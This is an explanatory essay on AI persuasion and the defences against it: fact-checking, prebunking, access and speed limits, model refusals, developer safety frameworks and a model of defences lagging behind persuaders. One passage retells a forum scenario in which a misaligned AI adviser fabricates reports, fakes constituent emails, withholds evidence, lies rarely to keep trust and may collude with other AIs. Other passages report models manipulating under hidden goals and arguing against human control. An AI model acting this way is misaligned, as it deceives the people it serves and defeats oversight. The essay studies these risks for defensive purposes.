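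A fact-checking tool could be more selective, objecting to false claims and leaving true ones alone. People need this help, since the targets in the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which continuous monitoring helped people distinguish true information from false, but a monitor that made mistakes could turn them away from accurate information. A checker would also do little against a persuader that makes only true claims but omits other relevant facts.

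Checking can also happen after the conversation. In the experiments where an AI promoted conspiracy theories, a later correction undid the effect. This is good evidence that people can recover from one misleading conversation, provided that someone knows it happened and the misled person agrees to a corrective one.

Another defence is to have a second AI argue the other side. The nearest test is *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), in which a bot joined group discussions. Participants then expressed a greater number of distinct arguments themselves, even when a label identified the bot as an AI moderator. But they didn't find the discussion more open to different viewpoints, and the study didn't test whether hearing more arguments made them harder to persuade.

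An opposing AI should at least fill in what a one-sided persuader leaves out. But if the two are equally persuasive, their effects may cancel out, which would block a correct argument as effectively as a false one. Debate would favour true claims only if they were easier to defend than false ones. In the conspiracy experiments, true claims had no consistent advantage when the AI was free to lie, although those conversations had no opponent to expose the lies.

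### Training people before they meet a persuader

Inoculation, also called prebunking, shows people weakened examples of manipulative techniques so that they recognise them later. In the game *Bad News*, for example, players take the role of someone who spreads misinformation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation made people better at telling good information from bad without making them distrust everything.

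However, this evidence comes mainly from static media, such as tweets, and much of it concerns misinformation written by humans. It may not transfer to conversations with AI. Unlike a tweet, an AI can change tactics when the reader seems doubtful, and it can mix one manipulative reply with ten helpful ones. AI persuaders also seem to succeed largely by supplying many factual claims. Someone who has learned to recognise scare tactics would find few of them in a calm list of 37 claims, even if several were false.

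Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested this by briefing some participants on the five patterns before they talked to the AI. The briefing didn't significantly reduce how often they followed manipulative advice, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Training against emotional manipulation also had limited benefits in an earlier set of five studies with 7,286 people. It made people better at identifying the manipulation, but they became better at telling true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

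Orchinik and Rand also warned people before the conversation, and their warning worked better. It alerted people to the AI's possible motive instead of teaching them specific techniques, so it may still apply when the AI changes its approach.

### Limiting access and speed

Some defences aim to limit a persuader's reach. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying among the company's ways of handling persuasion. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes checking users' identities and policing accounts among the measures the company might apply to a dangerously capable model. Such checks could make it harder for one person to run a thousand chatbot accounts under false names.

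The effect of these restrictions is hard to measure because it depends on what excluded persuaders do next. A campaign that loses access to one company's model can try another company's or download an open one. In the 2025 experiments, a small open model that chose the replies predicted to be most persuasive was as persuasive as GPT-4o.

Rules could also limit the speed and length of an AI's messages. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human speed and message length, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 30%. Applying such a limit to all chatbots would be a poor defence, because a chatbot that takes a minute and a half to send 51 words is also worse at useful tasks such as explaining a tax form. Limiting only campaign chatbots would inconvenience the public less.

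### Models that refuse

Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but this prevents harmful persuasion only if the model recognises it as harmful. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested this with 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories, arguments for weakening human control of AI, and calls to join terrorist groups. They told one model to persuade, had a second play a person who disagreed, and used a third to judge whether each message tried to persuade.

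Models that always refused direct requests for help with a crime often agreed to persuade someone else to commit it. Even the most cautious model tried to persuade in about a quarter of the plainly harmful cases. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported very different results for newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion in the plainly harmful cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, while its predecessor had done so in 35% of them.

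When set to do little reasoning before each answer, Gemini attempted harmful persuasion about 90% of the time, compared with about 25% when set to do more. The two rival models stayed near zero at both settings. Developers can therefore make models refuse such requests reliably, but a new version can lose this behaviour. All three companies have since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

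A model can refuse to help a terrorist recruiter and still encourage a smoker to quit. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracy theories or against human control of AI only 15–20% of the time. On ordinary political issues, commercial models argued as instructed throughout the 2026 contest. A general ban on political arguments would also stop a student from using a model to prepare for a debate.

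Developers could instead let models argue but stop them from lying. In the conspiracy experiments, telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting false theories, which makes this one of the few tested defences that mainly weakened false persuasion. A dishonest operator would leave that instruction out, so developers would have to train the model to be accurate. Even then, the AI could mislead people with carefully chosen facts.

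### What OpenAI and Google watch for

Developers also need to know when a model has become dangerously persuasive. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four main risks, alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and AI acting on its own. The most severe level, "critical", applied to a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, which is close to the strong version of Altman's prediction.

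When OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025, it moved the risk to other parts of its safety work: restrictions on political use, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem, but argued that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from tracking it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have restored persuasion to the list since.

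Google DeepMind, by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and the April 2026 version still includes it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm can reasonably be expected. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends against very costly security for such a model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and partly because it considers social defences against large-scale misuse to be viable. The second reason depends on defences like those described above, the better of which removed perhaps a quarter to a half of a single conversation's effect.

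Google DeepMind has also published its method for testing models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or health with the model, which the researchers had given a hidden goal. In one condition they told it to use specific manipulative tactics, and in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards. The researchers then measured people's beliefs and whether they would commit to actions, including ones involving money.

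The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, although the results varied by subject and country. Google DeepMind reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) that the model was least effective on health. It used manipulative tactics most often when told to, but using them more often didn't consistently make it more successful. This is a problem for any defence that counts suspicious tactics, because a model could use fewer of them and remain just as persuasive.

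Akbulut and colleagues could test only mild harm, because deliberately causing participants serious harm would be unethical. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Experiments like theirs can therefore show that a model is becoming more manipulative, but they can't directly show that it has crossed the legal threshold or Google's own.

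These tests also need enough participants to detect a change. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro, it reported that the model attempted manipulation more often than earlier models, but that Google had no evidence the model was more successful. Kowal and colleagues pointed out that, on one measure, the model's odds of changing someone's mind were on average more than double those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The estimate was so uncertain that even this increase wasn't statistically significant.

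## Could persuasion improve faster than defences?

AI may become more persuasive while people are still building a defence against it. If a persuader's attitude shift grows by g points a year, and a defence takes L years to develop and spread, the defence will face a persuader stronger than the one it was built for by

gap = g × L

If AI's persuasive effect grows by 2 points a year and a defence takes 18 months to build, a team that starts work when AI moves people by 12 points will finish when it moves them by 15, a gap of 3 points.

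If g and L stay the same and defenders are always working on a new version, they stay 3 points behind. The gap widens only if AI starts to improve faster, new defences take longer, or people leave an old defence in place. A rule that takes 18 months to introduce and then stays unchanged for five years will, by the end, face a persuader 13 points stronger than the one it was written to counter. If persuasion reached a ceiling, g would fall to zero and defences would catch up L years later.

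Nobody has good estimates of either number. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the version from seven months earlier, or 6 points a year, but that is only one pair of versions. Steady growth would also be hard to sustain within a single conversation, because nobody can weigh an ever-growing number of factual claims.

L varies even more. A company can add a short warning to its website in a day. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's rule that users must know they are dealing with a chatbot took effect in August 2026.

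### Defences that don't depend on the persuader's strength

How much a 3-point gap matters depends on how the defence works.

| Defence | Shift that remains when AI moves people by 12 points | Shift that remains when AI moves people by 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 6 points | 6 | 9 |
| Halves the effect | 6 | 7.5 |
| The person never joins the conversation | 0 | 0 |

Some defences work equally well however persuasive a message is, such as deleting it unread. Independent confirmation can work in a similar way. Suppose a clerk gets a message, apparently from her director, asking for an urgent payment. If she always phones the director on the number the company has on file before paying, it makes no difference how convincing the message was.

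A better persuader might talk her out of phoning, so the company could also have its bank refuse any payment that a second employee hasn't approved. But if the persuader can reach the second employee too, being more persuasive helps it again. If each employee gives in 10% of the time, independently of the other, both give in 1% of the time. If a stronger persuader raises each one's chance to 30%, both give in 9% of the time, so tripling its success with each person makes it nine times as successful against the rule.

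### Why defences might lag

A company can replace the model behind a chatbot for all its users overnight, while a school system that wants to teach children about AI persuasion has to write lessons, train teachers and wait for the children to grow up.

People also have to notice a problem before they can work on a defence. A bank can see that money is missing, but someone persuaded of something false thinks they have learned something. Researchers can be slow to notice too. Linch wrote in October 2026 that it was hard to know how persuasive AI was then, or even three months earlier. AI had beaten the coached debaters by about November 2025, but Hackenburg didn't publish the result until June 2026. At 2 points a year, that seven-month delay alone adds more than a point to the gap.

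In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo gave several reasons why persuasion tools might outpace countermeasures. People have partly defended themselves by learning to recognise old tricks, but the propagandists they faced learned slowly, from noisy and delayed signals. Software that learns constantly from a whole population could find new tricks faster. Some strategies may also work only when the details are exactly right, and no human has had enough data to refine them. Others may be untried because they are expensive, risky or immoral. Once the cost falls far enough for someone to try them, success could quickly attract richer imitators.

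Some evidence supports the first of these reasons. In the 2025 experiments, learning from earlier conversations made a small model much more persuasive, but it helped commercial models far less. It also still takes a long time to find out whether a change of mind lasts. Kokotajlo's claim about untried methods is a guess about what people would find if they looked.

He called the whole argument speculation and expected only gradual change that would leave society somewhat worse at working out what is true. He thought even that could matter a great deal, and gave the example of a tool that makes a message spread 10% faster. If the extra 10% applies every time people pass the message on, the 20th round of sharing will reach almost seven times (1.1²⁰) as many new people as it otherwise would.

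### An adviser that is usually right

Refusing to engage with a persuader is hard when it is also useful. Jones and Bergen warned that people who treat models as assistants, colleagues or partners might come to defer to them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from January 2026, develops this into a detailed scenario. It argues that a persuasive AI would be more like people's best adviser than the salesman they imagine.

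In the scenario, an AI outperforms humans at every job they can do remotely and is trying to make people believe particular falsehoods, either because someone sabotaged its training or because it seeks power.

In the writer's example, the AI wants a politician to stop trusting a colleague who has advised her for years. It tells her that he is secretly undermining her. Her chief of staff mentions that he has hardly been at work. The AI fabricates a think tank report saying that his foreign policy advice has been consistently wrong. Emails from constituents, some of them fake, demand action on the issue he told her to ignore. When she asks for evidence in his favour, the AI gives her the weakest it can find. She also remembers that after she dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, her state spent $40 million on emergency repairs.

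She has good reasons to believe the AI. Suppose that, of its 1,000 recommendations, 990 are sound and gain her 1 unit each, while ten are lies that lose her 50 units each. Following them all gains her 490 units, which is better than ignoring them all, even if she knows that ten are lies. If she stops to check everything, rivals who trust their AI will move faster. The writer therefore expects people who distrust AI to fall behind.

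But she can trust the AI on small matters and look for confirmation on large ones. This makes sense if the worst lies do far more than 50 units of harm, as a lie that makes her lose her most loyal colleague might. It is hard, though, to find confirmation that doesn't come from the same AI. Suppose she starts out undecided, and six sources support the accusation, each of which is four times as likely to support a true accusation as a false one. If the sources are independent, the odds that the accusation is true are 4⁶ to 1, or 4,096 to 1. If all six are repeating the same AI, they count as one source, and the odds are only 4 to 1.

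The writer suggests keeping sources separate, for instance by not letting copies of an AI used across a government share a large memory. Outside researchers could test models for honesty, and developers could offer an AI rewards for reporting its own lies. The writer doubts that any of this would be enough, because people would always have to be on guard while the AI needs to succeed only occasionally.

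But vigilance doesn't have to be perfect. If five of the 1,000 recommendations are lies and the politician thoroughly checks 50 at random, she has about a 23% chance of catching at least one lie. If the same happens every year, her chance rises to about 54% over three years. Catching one lie could make her trust the AI much less, as seems to have happened with Claude in the ten-question quiz. An AI would therefore have to lie rarely to keep its influence.

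Institutions have already acted on false information from AI, though apparently nobody meant to mislead them. One reader of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* described how British police banned Israeli fans from a football match, citing evidence that an AI had made up, including a visit the team had never made to Britain. The local police chief resigned. The case shows that officials may trust AI without checking, but also that others can expose a false claim when there is a public record. A claim that a colleague is disloyal would be much harder to check.

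Another reader objected that the scenario hardly depends on persuasion. Human technical advisers also have political biases and exaggerate the dangers they specialise in, and democracies have survived their influence. This critic expects AI advisers to be similar, unless decision-makers can no longer understand the issues even with help from advisers who disagree, which the critic would call the problem of making trustworthy advisers. The writer replied that an AI could influence far more decision-makers than a human adviser and would also summarise much of what they read, but agreed that it might not need to be especially persuasive.

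The critic is right that this is mostly a different problem. McKenna makes a similar distinction between influence and persuasion. If someone adopts a political commentator's view merely on learning that the commentator holds it, the commentator has influenced them but hasn't persuaded them. An AI could gain this kind of influence by giving good advice about budgets and bridges. Its score in a persuasion experiment might not change, in which case g would be zero while its power over its users kept growing. Warnings about manipulative tactics would do little to stop that growth.

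The scenario also doesn't support Altman's prediction, because it begins with an AI that is already better than people at nearly all computer work.

### Why defences might keep up

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* came out of a debate in which the writer's opponent argued that people adapt to new tricks. It accepts that society has usually resisted attempts to seize power, but says this resistance failed when a political genius appeared during a crisis.

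The quiz takers' growing distrust of Claude is direct evidence that people adapt. Very few voters answer campaign texts, which suggests that people already have a habit of ignoring strangers who want something. This defence needs no time to develop, so its L is zero. Outsiders can also uncover organised campaigns. Tadepalli mentions that the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China.

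In these cases, though, people had a clue that something was wrong. The quiz takers knew some of the answers, and the texts came from strangers. Adaptation can take much longer when the harm is slow and someone is working to hide it. Scientists had strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, but tobacco companies disputed it for decades.

Defenders also have AI, and software that checks messages for manipulation can be updated as quickly as the persuader. This would greatly shorten L for people who already use the software. A company that runs a chatbot can also search all its conversations for lies that no single user would recognise, although this doesn't help if the company is the persuader.

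A checker also has to avoid too many false alarms. Suppose 1 in 100 messages is manipulative, and the checker catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 messages, it flags 90 manipulative ones and 495 harmless ones. About 85% of its warnings are false, so people may learn to ignore them. A persuader with a copy of the checker can reword each message until it passes. A checker weaker than the persuader might also be persuaded, since Maritaca AI's *Persuasion by artificial intelligence* found that the stronger model tends to win when two models argue.

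Rival persuaders may cancel each other out, but only among people who hear both. Suppose two equally persuasive AIs push people 10 points in opposite directions. If 40% of people hear only the first, 20% hear only the second and the rest hear both, the average shift is 2 points. But 60% of people have moved 10 points, some one way and some the other, so the public is more divided than the small average shift suggests.

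The rivals may not be equally strong either. Kokotajlo thought larger ideologies would have more money and data for building persuasion tools, leaving the world with fewer and more powerful ideologies. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expected the opposite, that AI would let more people compete for power and so spread it more evenly. The 2025 experiments partly support this view, since a small open model could be made as persuasive as an early GPT-4o. But people with a persuasive model still need an audience, which the companies with the most popular chatbots already have.

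Rivalry also doesn't correct a bias that both sides share. If two campaigns use models that overstate how reliable AI is, a voter who hears both gets the same false impression twice. Companies that compete for customers might still all prefer light regulation of AI. According to the trusted-adviser scenario, AIs with different goals might still cooperate, or might never be in a position to see each other's lies. Even if one AI exposed another's lie, the politician might dismiss the lie as an ordinary mistake, or simply pick one AI to believe.

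Fact-checking might seem a strong defence against AI persuasion, which relies heavily on factual claims. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the 2025 experiments, reports an estimate that each checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of attitude change. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, a model became much less persuasive when told not to use facts.

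But removing only the false claims may not make the AI much less persuasive. Even in the most persuasive set of conversations from 2025, only six or seven of the AI's 22 or so claims were inaccurate. If each claim really added 0.3 points, deleting the false ones would remove about 2 of the 15.9 points. Showing people the errors might help more, by making them doubt the AI's other claims.

A persuader can also mislead with carefully chosen facts, or may not need to mislead at all. Binder, for example, imagines an AI that finds actions that benefit both sides. A fact-checker would find nothing to object to, even if those actions also gave the AI a great deal of power.

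In some disputes, there is no authority that both sides trust to decide who is right. McKenna gives the example of health officials who use persuasive AI to promote a vaccine. People who distrust the vaccine will see this as illegitimate, whatever the officials' fact-checkers conclude. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that the greater danger may come after developers have solved alignment in a narrow sense, roughly by getting AI to do what its operators intend. People might still lack the philosophical competence to handle persuasive arguments about what they ought to want, and they couldn't settle those questions by checking a database.

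### Evidence and analogy

| Premise | Direct evidence | What people infer or assume |
|---|---|---|
| AI persuasion keeps improving | Newer models have often beaten older ones | That it will keep improving at a similar rate |
| Defences arrive late | The AI Act's chatbot rule took over five years | That other defences will be as slow |
| People don't notice when AI misleads them | Targets could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones | That they would still not notice after months of use |
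| People who distrust AI fall behind | Little so far | A comparison with companies slowed down by rules |
| Societies adapt | Quiz takers grew wary, and voters ignore texts | That people will grow as wary of an assistant they rely on |
| Rival persuaders cancel out | Small open models can be made persuasive | That most people will hear both sides |
| Checking protects people | A later correction undid belief in conspiracy theories | That it also works against selective but true claims |

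Both sides can use the same historical examples, so history doesn't settle the matter. Kokotajlo suggested that the printing press and radio had each given persuaders an advantage, and mentioned claims that they contributed to religious wars and totalitarianism. A reader replied that a few groups control a new medium at first, and that public debate improves as more voices join. Kokotajlo wasn't convinced this would happen with social media, since almost everyone was already on it.
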